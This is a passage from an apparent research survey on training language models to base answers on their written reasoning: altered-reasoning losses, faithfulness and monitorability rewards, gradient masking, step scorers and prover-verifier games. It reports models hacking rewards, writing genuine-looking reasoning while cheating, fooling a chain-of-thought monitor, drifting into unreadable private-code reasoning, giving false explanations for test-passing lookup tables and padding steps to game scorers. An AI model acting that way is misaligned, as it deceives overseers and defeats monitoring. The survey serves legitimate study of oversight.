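All of these methods treat it as a fault when a model's answer stays the same after a reasoning step is corrupted, but sometimes that is the right response. When Paul and colleagues gave GPT-4 altered reasoning for mathematics problems, it often judged the steps to be incorrect and continued with correct ones. This lowered its indirect effect, so GPT-4 looked less faithful because it had caught the mistake. Akter and colleagues likewise list among their method's failures cases where a model dismisses a nonsensical edit. FRODO goes furthest, since one of its losses explicitly trains the model to give a wrong answer after wrong reasoning.

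The accuracy results suggest that the training does limited damage, at least on ordinary questions. If the models had often been reaching correct answers despite faulty reasoning, training them to follow the text should have lowered accuracy by more than a point. But benchmark accuracy doesn't show whether a model can still spot an error in reasoning that someone gives it to check.

Basu and Chakraborty ran a test of that kind on existing models. They changed a number in a model's calculation and asked whether the calculation was correct. Across 11 models, those that depended more on individual steps were slightly better at detecting errors, but the correlation was not statistically significant (r = 0.44, p = 0.14). These models also tended to agree more often with a wrong conclusion that the researchers had attached to their reasoning, though this correlation was not significant either.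 None of the 11 models had received the proposed training, so the results provide little evidence about its effects.

One possible defence is that a model should write out its corrections, where a reader can see them, and then follow the corrected text. Training the answer to follow the text allows this, but FRODO and sensitivity regularization both make the model answer straight after the altered reasoning, so it never practises writing a correction. Neither team appears to have answered this objection directly.

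### Altered reasoning and the model's own reasoning

These experiments show how a model responds to tampered reasoning, but not what it does normally. Intact reasoning usually points to the same answer as the question does, so the answer alone can't reveal whether the model used the reasoning or the question. This is why the hypothetical model that checks its reasoning but never calculates with it would pass the sensitivity test.

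Akter and colleagues reply to a version of this concern by arguing that varied edits prevent the model from learning a superficial rule. They report 85.1% sensitivity on GSM8K with the editing network, compared with 71.3% with a fixed set of swaps, and label the higher figure "genuine faithfulness". But both figures come from the same sensitivity test, so comparing them can't establish whether that test measures faithfulness. A stricter score would count only answers that follow from the altered step, such as 28 in the crayon problem. That would at least show that the model had done the altered calculation.

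Paul and colleagues are more cautious, conceding that their analysis does not evaluate the model's internal reasoning. Their tests of FRODO's reliance on written reasoning also used text from GPT-4, so they measured how the answering model responds to another model's reasoning.

A model that always follows its own reasoning can still rationalize, because a cue may have biased the reasoning itself. Neither team planted such a cue in its main tests.

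## Changing rewards and updates in reinforcement learning so that the answer depends on the reasoning

FRODO and sensitivity regularization both train a model on altered reasoning. Reinforcement learning can similarly encourage a model to base its answers on reasoning it writes itself. Researchers can change the reward so that a response earns more when its answer depends on its reasoning. Alternatively, they can keep the reward the same and change the update, the step that adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

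### Adding causal importance or sufficiency to the reward

After finding that outcome rewards often lowered causal importance (CIR, the effect of cutting the reasoning short) and sufficiency (SR, whether a second model can get the same answer without the question), Yu and colleagues tried rewarding each score directly. If r is the outcome reward, which lies between 0 and 1, a response earns one of these totals:

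reward = r + α · SR

reward = r + β · CIR

The best weights were α = 1 and β = 1. To save computation, the researchers cut the reasoning at ten points instead of after every token.

With α = 1, a wrong answer with sufficient reasoning earns as much as a correct answer with insufficient reasoning. The model still finished about as accurate as one trained on outcomes alone. Each reward generally raised both scores. The gain in the unrewarded score is the better evidence, because training on a score nearly always improves that score. A stricter version of sufficiency, which ignores any restatement of the question, also rose.

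The accuracy result is better supported for causal importance than for sufficiency. Yu and colleagues trained three more models with β = 0.8, and these again matched the final accuracy of outcome-only training, though they learned more slowly at first. The researchers did not repeat the sufficiency experiment because the second model's answers cost too much.

Both rewards led to more concrete steps and explicit calculations, but these didn't always make sense. One puzzle was to find how many swaps would make the digits of a binary string alternate. The model trained for causal importance filled two lists with three-digit numbers that had no apparent source, then answered 557, although the string had only 11 digits. The model trained for sufficiency quoted the string. On tasks where the original model was almost always wrong, neither reward reliably improved accuracy, since neither provides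 information about how to solve the task.

### Starting with a few expert examples

Expert examples can supply that information. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both scores had been close to zero, including small sudokus and matrix rotations. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the reasoning in these solutions, without the final answers, and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The table gives approximate scores at the end of training.

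| Expert examples | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning that starts weak usually stays weak, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already writes. Even two examples seem to have given it useful reasoning to strengthen. A smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model also improved on both scores with either expert examples or the causal importance reward.

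### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its reasoning carries information about its answer beyond what the prompt already provides. They try to increase this information, written I(A; C | P), where A is the answer, C is the reasoning and P is the prompt.

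The model writes 16 responses to each prompt. The score for response i is:

Îᵢ = log p(Aᵢ | Cᵢ, P) − log [(1/16) · Σ p(Aᵢ | Cₖ, P)], summed over k = 1, …, 16

The first term uses the probability of the output after its own reasoning. The second uses its average probability after each of the 16 pieces of reasoning. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other 15, the average is about 0.097 and the score is 2.1. If the probability is 0.8 in all 16 cases, the score is zero, because it makes no difference which reasoning the model read.

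The researchers divide this score by the length of the output and add min(aÎ, b) to the reward, where a sets the scale and b is a cap. But a model that gives the same correct answer 16 times also scores zero, even if it used its reasoning every time, so the method suits tasks with varied outputs, such as writing programs.

Anwar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reasoning can reveal about a property Y of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Reading the reasoning C as well as the prompt P can improve an ideal observer's accuracy by at most √(2 · I(Y; C | P)). Reasoning that carries no information about the output therefore can't help. Informative reasoning may not help either, because the information may concern some other property of the output. The researchers point out that a post-hoc explanation can carry a lot of information about the answer, so this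 objective does not rule out rationalization. It mainly discourages reasoning that describes one thing before the model does another.

### Three tasks with a loophole

To test the reward, Anwar and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on three tasks that they could cheat on:

- **Python programming.** The model sees two tests and earns reward for passing them, so it can write code that works only for those inputs. A hidden third test reveals this.
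- **Difficult mathematics.** The grader accepts any negative number as a correct answer, and the instructions hint at this.
- **Formal mathematics.** The model translates a theorem into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It earns reward if the translation compiles, so a trivially true statement will do.

Another Qwen model read the prompt and the reasoning to judge whether the first model was cheating. In some runs, the first model earned extra reward when this monitor judged it honest.

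When trained on the task reward alone, the models in both mathematics tasks learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then cheat in the output. The monitor's accuracy dropped sharply, although the reward did not encourage concealment. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made the concealment worse. In the programming task, cheating declined for about 400 steps, then returned once the model had learned to fool the monitor.

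When the researchers added the information reward as well, the model stopped cheating in the programming task and never started cheating in the difficult mathematics task. In Lean, it cheated less but did not stop. Monitor accuracy stayed high in the first two tasks, close to the result of an "oracle" reward that requires knowing which outputs really cheat. The monitor probably contributed to the drop in cheating, because a model whose reasoning has to match its output must reveal any cheating, and the monitor then lowers its reward.

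The researchers also had GPT-5.4-mini rate how completely the reasoning accounted for the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Reward | Programming | Difficult mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The mathematics column gives a reason to distrust these ratings. The model that had learned to fool the monitor scored nearly as well as the one that didn't cheat, so its reasoning presumably fooled this judge too.

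### Copied answers and private codes

The information reward needs careful tuning for each model. When it was too strong, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote very simple reasoning and often failed to produce usable code. A distilled 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model stayed honest on the mathematics task but gave fewer correct answers than a model trained on the true reward.

A model could also raise its score by copying the answer into the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested this by training gpt-oss-120b for 500 steps on graduate-level science questions. With a standard prompt, the reasoning contained the answer at least twice in 3.8% of cases. This rose to 55.1% when the prompt explained that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, and to 26.0% when it described the formula and how to exploit it. The researchers stress that a judge found deliberate gaming in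 at most 1.1% of responses and that the information score rose only slightly. But the prompt alone doesn't seem to explain the copying, because the prompt that described the formula led to repeated copies in only 2.0% of cases when the model was trained with the task reward alone.

A more serious weakness is that the score uses the model's own probabilities, so reasoning in a private code would score well if the model could read it. To test for this, the researchers rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for solving equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044 while convincing the monitor that the model would fail. Without the information reward, the model left out steps. The monitor rejected almost all of its reasoning, but the model still solved about 60% of the equations.

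The researchers then added the information reward and trained the model five times. In one run, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and wrote out its steps. In three, it partly succeeded at both goals, sometimes by writing mistakes that it then ignored when answering. Before the last run, the researchers told the monitor to accept reasoning even if it seemed incomplete, so leaving out steps no longer fooled it reliably. In that run, the model's reasoning became unreadable and had by far the highest information score, but the model could no longer solve the equations well. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the score with a different model's probabilities, which would not reward a code that only the first model understands, but they have not tested this.

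### Four changes to the update

Jia and colleagues leave the reward unchanged. In ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and training compares their rewards. The model then processes the saved responses again in a forward pass, which computes the probability of each token. A backward pass works out how to adjust each weight to make the better responses more likely. This strengthens whatever helped produce a rewarded answer, including the shortcut. The researchers tried four ways to prevent that:

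- **Attention mask.** During the update's forward pass, the answer tokens can't draw directly on the prompt, because the researchers set the attention scores for those connections to minus infinity. The drawback is that the model wrote its response with access to the prompt, so the update no longer matches how it behaved.
- **Backward-only gradient mask.** The forward pass stays the same, but the backward pass sends no signal through the connections from answer to prompt. The answer can still use the prompt, but the update doesn't directly strengthen those connections.
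- **Gradients from reasoning positions only.** The learning signal still starts from the whole response, but only computations at the reasoning tokens can change the weights. The prompt and answer positions contribute no changes.
- **Adversarial perturbation.** The researchers add a small disturbance, δ = ε · sign(∇L), to the model's internal representation of the prompt, where L is the training loss. This pushes the loss up, and the model then trains with the disturbance in place. The method blocks nothing outright but makes the prompt a less dependable source. They call it FACT.

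None of these changes hides the prompt when the model is in use. The masks also let the reasoning tokens draw on the prompt during training, so information can still pass through the model's internal activity at those tokens without appearing in the written reasoning.

The methods differ a great deal in cost:

| Method | How the extra computation grows | Works with fast attention |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | With the square of the text's length | No |
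| Gradient mask | With the square of the text's length | No |
| Gradients from reasoning only | In proportion to length | Yes |
| Adversarial perturbation | In proportion to length and to the number of layers after the disturbance | Yes |

Fast attention refers to FlashAttention, which computes attention without storing a value for every pair of tokens. The two masks need those values. A prompt and response could total 2,816 tokens in the code experiment and 11,024 in the mathematics experiment, so the masks would need about 15 times as many of them in the mathematics experiment. Jia and colleagues judged the masks infeasible there.

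The researchers argue that changing the update avoids the simulators, judges or monitors that reward-based methods typically require. This is an advantage over the sufficiency reward, but not over the causal importance and information rewards, which need only the model's own probabilities.

### Arithmetic with hints that are usually right

In the first experiment, Jia and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 1B on multiplication and division problems. Each prompt included a Stanford professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time, and the model earned reward only for correct answers. The model could therefore reach about 75% accuracy just by repeating the guess.

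Ordinary reinforcement learning and most of the interventions levelled off near that figure. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but rarely mentioned the hinted number in its reasoning. All four interventions made it mention the number much more often. This measure is generous because it counts any reasoning that contains the number, including a correct calculation when the hint is right.

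A second test is more informative. The researchers changed the hinted number in either the prompt or the reasoning and measured how far the answer probabilities shifted. If R is the shift from changing the reasoning and Q the shift from changing the prompt, the score is:

(R − Q) / (R + Q)

For R = 0.6 and Q = 0.2, the score is 0.5, which means the reasoning had more influence. The score became increasingly negative under ordinary training. It stayed near or above zero with both masks and with gradients from reasoning only, while FACT gave less consistent improvements. Both shifts are KL divergences, which can be unreliable when a model is almost certain of its answer, but the scores agree with the model's behaviour. Training with gradients from reasoning only also made the model considerably more accurate when the hint was wrong, so the model partly avoided the shortcut as well as mentioning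 it more often.

### Code repair with exploitable tests

In the second experiment, Jia and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B faulty programs along with the tests that would determine its reward. The model could repair each program or write a lookup table, a list of the test inputs with their expected outputs. A lookup table passes those tests but fails on new inputs.

None of the interventions stopped the model from exploiting the tests. With every method, it soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but its pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32% as lookup tables became more common. After ordinary training, the model almost never revealed the lookup table in its reasoning, and the gradient mask did no better. The other three methods made it do so much more often, most consistently when only the reasoning positions contributed gradients. A separate test with a language model as judge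 gave similar results, as did training Gemma 3 12B.

A developer who reads the reasoning could catch this kind of cheating, but the model may not admit to it. The main measure counts a lookup table as visible if its code appears in the reasoning, whether or not the model says why it is there. In one printed example, the reasoning lists supposed faults in the program and then presents the lookup table as a corrected version, which gives the reader a false explanation for it.

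### Wrong hints that appear only in testing

The third experiment tests whether the benefit carries over to a cue the model never saw in training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 other problems. They compared ordinary training with just one alternative, which uses gradients from reasoning positions.

The two models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. But during ordinary training, the model less and less often disclosed the hints it followed. When gradients came only from the reasoning, explicit disclosure stayed stable, and the hint appeared at least implicitly in about 90% of the cases where the model followed it. This is better evidence than the hinted arithmetic, because neither model had trained on hints. Gradient-based measures also showed that the answer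 depended more on the reasoning and less on the prompt, including when the model followed a hint.

Jia and colleagues trained models with only 1 to 12 billion parameters, and their experiment without training hints used a single 7-billion-parameter model. Larger models can answer without written reasoning more often, so the shortcut may be harder to weaken in them. The shortcuts were also easy to recognize, since each was either a number in the prompt or a lookup table. The researchers say they still need to test larger models, longer tasks and subtler shortcuts.

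## Rewarding the correctness of each reasoning step

Changing the reward or the update can make an answer depend more on the reasoning, but the reasoning may still be wrong. A process reward addresses this by rewarding each step that is true and follows from the steps before it. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it would give full marks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct Putnam answer despite the invalid reasoning behind it.

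### Scoring a solution

Researchers usually build a process reward in four stages:

1. **Label the steps.** People read solutions written by a model and mark which steps are correct.
2. **Train a scorer.** A language model learns to predict these labels. Researchers call it a process reward model. It reads the problem and the steps so far, then gives the probability that the latest step is correct.
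3. **Combine the scores.** Multiplying them gives an estimate of the probability that every step is correct.
4. **Use the result.** The scorer can pick the best of many solutions, or its scores can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Suppose a fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The table shows two attempts to find the numerator x, with invented scores.

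| Step | Correct solution | Score | Faulty solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.98 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.98 |
| 2 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.95 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.08 |
| 3 | x = 14 | 0.97 | x = 7 | 0.50 |
| **Product** | | **0.90** | | **0.04** |

The faulty solution forgets to double the 7. If the scorer is choosing between the two, it picks the correct one. For reinforcement learning, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reward for step t as the logarithm of its score:

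r_t = log q(step t is correct | problem, steps 1 to t)

The second step would earn about −0.05 in the correct solution and −2.5 in the faulty one. These step rewards locate the mistake, whereas an outcome reward would penalize the whole faulty solution, including its correct first line.

### Right answers with faulty steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Annotators read a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, then marked the first step with a major mistake. A major mistake was a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The steps before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

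The researchers then measured how many of the model's correct answers had at least one faulty step in their reasoning. In every case, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a scorer selected one.

| Training | Selection | Correct answers with faulty steps | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
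| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome scorer | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome scorer | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Step scorer | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Imitation, then learning from an outcome scorer | Outcome scorer | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Imitation, then learning from a step scorer | Step scorer | 3.8% | 12.9% |

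Outcome supervision alone gave nearly the same accuracy as process supervision but much more faulty reasoning. However, process supervision in the second row means imitating complete human solutions, with no rewards for individual steps. Among models that began by imitating people, replacing the outcome scorer with a step scorer made a difference of less than a percentage point.

Uesato and colleagues attribute this result to the outcome scorer having learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but agreed with the final-answer labels, on which it was trained, only 77% of the time. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where incorrect steps rarely lead to a correct answer.

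The percentages are also noisy. The researchers checked 200 correct answers per model, and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a fault and 31.7% if one was enough.

In one faulty solution, the model had to work out how many face masks someone uses in two days if they use two on each of three daily outings. It multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6, then 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12, but it justified the second multiplication by stating that "there are 2 days in a day". Judging by the numbers, the model seems to have used its written work, even though one step was nonsense.

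### A larger set of human labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels. The researchers collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions that a model based on GPT-4 wrote for problems from MATH. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current scorer rated highly, because the scorer must have missed a mistake in each one.

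The step scorer selected a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem. The 78.2% result is now mainly of historical interest. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step scorer reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome scorer and 61.3% for majority voting.

The two scorers had trained on different solutions, so that comparison is imperfect. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large step scorer to label the same solutions for smaller scorers, and those trained on step labels still did better. They think Uesato and colleagues saw less benefit because that study used far fewer labels.

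Lightman and colleagues found that step labels make a scorer better at choosing between solutions. They did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't show how such training would change a model's reasoning.

### Labels without annotators

Human labels are expensive, so later researchers automated the labeling. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the most common approach, which Math-Shepherd and similar projects use. A model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how many continuations reach the correct answer. For example, if the correct answer is 14 and seven of eight continuations from "5x = 6x − 14" reach it, that step scores 0.875.

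This method measures whether a solution can still succeed, not whether the step is valid. If the model can recall that the answer is 14, it may reach 14 even after a false step, which will then be labeled correct. The labels are therefore least reliable when the model takes its answer from the prompt and ignores the reasoning.

The step scorer GenPRM, described in *PRO-Step* (2026), writes out its reasons before it judges a step. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), some researchers train step scorers with formal verification tools instead of human labels. Step scoring has also spread beyond mathematics. *PRO-Step* scores reasoning that draws on retrieved documents, and *BioPRM* (2026) checks the steps of laboratory protocols.

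*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that step scorers usually generalize poorly to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. The scorers also did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticize each step.

Reinforcement learning adds a further problem, because the model can learn to exploit the scorer. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports two examples from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

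- **Adding solved problems.** Without strict formatting rules, the model appended unrelated problems that it had already solved. With step scorers, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps of training.
- **Splitting steps.** When 40% of the reward depended on the average step score, the model broke simple operations into many tiny steps. One mistake among three steps leaves 67% correct, but one among ten leaves 90%.

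*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that rewarding steps for agreeing with a source text led small models to write steps that were correct but added no information. Its remedy includes a penalty for such steps, detected by comparing each sentence with the most similar earlier one. *VeriGate* (2026) concludes that using a learned step scorer as the main reward is problematic.

### Why correct steps do not show reliance

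Even a perfect step scorer would not rule out post-hoc rationalization. The argument is short:

1. A step scorer judges only the problem and the written steps.
2. If two models write the same steps, they get the same score, however each of them arrived at its answer.
3. A model can know an answer without reasoning and still write a valid derivation of it.
4. A step reward therefore can't favour a model that used its derivation over one that didn't.

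A model that remembers from training that the answer to the fraction problem is 14 could still write the three correct steps and receive the same 0.90 as a model that needed them to find the answer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about any reward model that judges reasoning only from the generated text.

Models often can't solve hard problems, such as tracking letters through many swaps, without reasoning, so the premise that the model can know the answer without reasoning is the easiest to question. On these problems, a model that writes correct steps will normally rely on them, but the difficulty of the task ensures this and the reward adds nothing. On easy questions, which a model can answer equally well without reasoning, rewarding each step could produce flawless reasoning that has no effect on the answer.

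Step rewards should still prevent some rationalization. If a question has only one correct answer, true premises and valid steps can't lead to a different one, so an argument for a professor's wrong suggestion must contain a mistake. A good scorer would penalize that mistake, but it wouldn't penalize a rationalization of a correct answer if the argument had no mistakes.

### Looking for evidence of reliance

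To test whether process rewards make a model rely more on its written reasoning, researchers could train one copy of the model with an outcome reward and another with a process reward, then truncate or corrupt each copy's reasoning and compare how often the answers change. Neither Uesato and colleagues nor Lightman and colleagues ran this test, and the later results that sound most relevant measure other things.

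*GRACE* (2026) reports that a step reward made Qwen3 models both more accurate and more faithful. With only a task reward, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's faithfulness score fell from 67.7 to 63.6. But "faithful" here means that the steps agree with the text the model was given, which isn't evidence that the answer depends on the steps.

*Beyond Final Answers* (2026) proposes a "Causal Process Reward". A correct answer earns a fixed bonus plus a second bonus that depends on how closely the steps match a reference solution. A wrong answer earns only 30% of the second bonus. Despite its name, the reward doesn't test whether the steps caused the answer, so a model that recalled the answer and then wrote out the reference steps would earn the full reward.

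*CRoS* (2026) rewards the causal effect of the reasoning on the answer, using scrambled versions of the reasoning. The trained models acknowledged hints 34.0% of the time, compared with 20.2% for the best alternative, and their reasoning scored slightly higher for quality (43.4% against 41.4%). This suggests that rewarding a model for relying on its reasoning can slightly improve the steps, but it doesn't show whether rewarding better steps makes the model rely on them more.

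The best reason to expect process rewards to increase models' reliance on their written reasoning is indirect. In the arithmetic experiment by Wang, Alazali and Zhong, tiny models stopped using written steps once too many were wrong. If larger models behave similarly, more accurate steps might lead them to rely more on their reasoning. But the correct, uninformative steps described in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* would reduce that reliance, since they give the answer nothing to depend on. On present evidence, process rewards improve the steps, but their effect on reliance is unknown.

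### When reviewers cannot check a step

Chua and colleagues doubt that step rewards will remove even invalid reasoning in difficult subjects. If a step depends on an empirical claim that is hard to verify, a coherent argument for a biased answer may convince the reviewer. Training would then reward the model for writing persuasive rationalizations. Similarly, when the researchers rated biased responses on MMLU, they could judge whether an argument was coherent but not which answer was correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also notes that models can fabricate evidence or logical steps to persuade evaluators.

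The early mathematics studies largely avoided this problem by giving annotators the correct answer or a reference solution. An annotator who knows that x is 14 is unlikely to accept a clever argument for 7. This method does not work for questions whose answers nobody knows.

The best reply is to give no credit for steps that are hard to check. Lightman and colleagues instructed reviewers to accept a step only if its calculations were easy to verify. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step scoring to other subjects, similarly labels a step "BAD" if checking it takes extensive effort. With such a rule, a model could no longer earn reward for a step just because a reviewer couldn't refute it.

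This rule also penalizes true steps that take expertise to verify, and it can miss a one-sided argument made entirely of true, simple statements. Chua and colleagues partly answer their own objection by arguing that if only one line of reasoning is correct, rewarding correctness also makes the reasoning consistent. This answer works for many mathematics problems, but the objection still applies to open-ended questions with several defensible arguments.

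### Training against a weaker checker

Another way to deal with persuasive mistakes is to train the checker to resist them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems. They aimed to make the reasoning legible, meaning clear and easy to check. The method requires correct final answers but no step labels.

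A large model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. When it is "helpful", it should write correct solutions that convince a much smaller model, the verifier. When it is "sneaky", it should write incorrect solutions that are just as convincing. Training alternates between the two models over several rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including sneaky solutions from earlier rounds.
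2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning to convince the new verifier in both roles.

Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch. In the helpful role, the reward is:

- V′, if V′ is above zero and the answer is correct
- −V′, if V′ is above zero and the answer is wrong
- −1, if V′ is zero or below

A helpful solution with V′ = 1.5 earns 1.5 if it is correct and −1.5 if it is wrong. A correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average earns −1, which may be one reason accuracy suffers. In the sneaky role, the rewards for correct and wrong solutions are swapped.

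Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover only to give correct answers. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. With prover-verifier training, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct. Sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, but that result comes from a pilot study the researchers call potentially flawed.

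Training worked when the verifier used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power and became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to follow.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that training for legibility lowered accuracy to about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correct answers. To try to avoid this loss, they train a solver only for accuracy and use a second model, a translator, to rewrite its solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested dividing the work similarly.

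Kim and Lee used Llama 2 7B for the solver and translator. The solver was 57.0% accurate, and accuracy after translation was 56.9%. Their version of ordinary prover-verifier training reached 22.3%. This gap probably exaggerates their method's advantage, because the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, as they acknowledge. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

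*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) applies a related idea to individual steps. One model introduces errors into correct steps, and the step scorer learns to detect them.

These methods can make it easier to tell whether a solution is correct, but that is a different goal from faithfulness. Kirchner and colleagues say that legibility concerns whether a solution is correct, "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". The translator is the most extreme example, because it is meant to write a convincing justification for an answer another model has already chosen. Kim and Lee call the translator "faithful" when it keeps the solver's answer, even if its proof has nothing in common with how the solver found that answer.

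## What goes wrong when a faithfulness score becomes the training target

A model can exploit a step scorer by splitting its steps or adding problems it has already solved, and rewards for faithfulness have the same weakness. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) states Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so every faithfulness score is a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies faithfulness. Training can raise the score by making the reasoning more faithful or by changing anything else that affects the score.

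### Repeating the question

The sufficiency reward depends on a second model, given the first model's reasoning, reaching the same answer with and without the question. The first model could earn this reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so that the second model would have the question both times.

Yu and colleagues built a stricter score, SR–, to test for this. It deletes the answer and every paraphrase of the question from the reasoning, then makes the same comparison. Suppose the task is to solve 91a + 101 = 2103. Reasoning that only repeats the equation would be deleted entirely, but reasoning that also works out 91a = 2002 would keep that line, which is enough to find a = 22.

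SR– still rose when the researchers trained with the added rewards, so copying the question can't explain the whole gain. They also found that the steps became more concrete, but this evidence is not fully independent, because GPT-4o-mini both judged the concreteness and supplied the answers used for the sufficiency reward. In the same check, the wording was less varied than after training on expert examples.

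SR– can still reward reasoning that contradicts the model's answer. In one response from the model trained for sufficiency, the reasoning adds two hexadecimal numbers to get 0x45befea53, but the final answer is −0xa. The published formula compares the second model's two answers with each other and doesn't use the first model's answer. If the second model reached 0x45befea53 both times, this reasoning would get the maximum score.

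Causal importance has a different loophole, because it leaves the answer in the reasoning. If the first 90% of the reasoning is meaningless and the rest states the answer, raising the answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.95, the score is about 0.45, which is high for this measure. A response from the model trained on causal importance shows how this could happen. When asked how many ones a number has in binary, the model wrote a string containing eight ones and then stated that there were sixteen. This probably isn't typical, since training on causal importance also raised sufficiency, which is scored with the answer removed.

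### Leaking the answer to a simulator

A model can game a simulatability reward in a similar way if the simulator has to predict the model's answer to the same question. An explanation that ends "so the answer is B" makes the prediction trivial. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a score that controls for explanations that give away the answer.

Their simulator predicts the model's answer ŷ three times: from the question x, from the explanation e, and from both. An explanation leaks if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. The researchers separate leaking explanations from the rest, measure how much the explanation improves the simulator's accuracy in each group, and average the two results:

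LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

LASₖ = average of [correct(ŷ | x, e) − correct(ŷ | x)] within group k

Here k is 1 for leaking explanations and 0 for the others, and "correct" is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and improve the simulator's accuracy by 40 points, while the other 20 lower it by 10. The overall improvement is 30 points, but the adjusted score weights the two groups equally, so it is (40 − 10) / 2 = 15. Leaking more often therefore doesn't raise the score by itself.

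The adjustment greatly changes the ranking of explanations. The table shows results for commonsense questions, using T5-Base, a small language model.

| How the explanation was written | Simulator accuracy | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| By people | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| For every option, before the model chooses one | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| After the model has answered | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Before the answer, which then draws on it | 82.2% | 3.8 |
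| From the question alone, by a model that answers separately | 81.1% | −7.1 |

Explanations written after the answer improved the simulator's accuracy more than any others, including human ones, but their adjusted score was about zero. Asking people to rate the explanations would not have revealed the problem, because crowdworkers' ratings depended more on whether an explanation leaked the answer than on whether it helped the simulator.

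Hase and colleagues then trained models to help the simulator while penalizing leakage. The reward was:

reward = α · p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) · p(ŷ | e)

The first term is the probability the simulator assigns to the right prediction when given the question and explanation, the second is the probability it assigns when given the explanation alone, and α sets the balance between them. With one version of the training, leakage on the commonsense questions fell from 85.6% to 75.2%. But only one of four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant, so penalizing leakage did not reliably make explanations more informative.

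The score also doesn't penalize rationalization. On both datasets, explanations written with an answer already given scored higher than comparable explanations written from the question alone.

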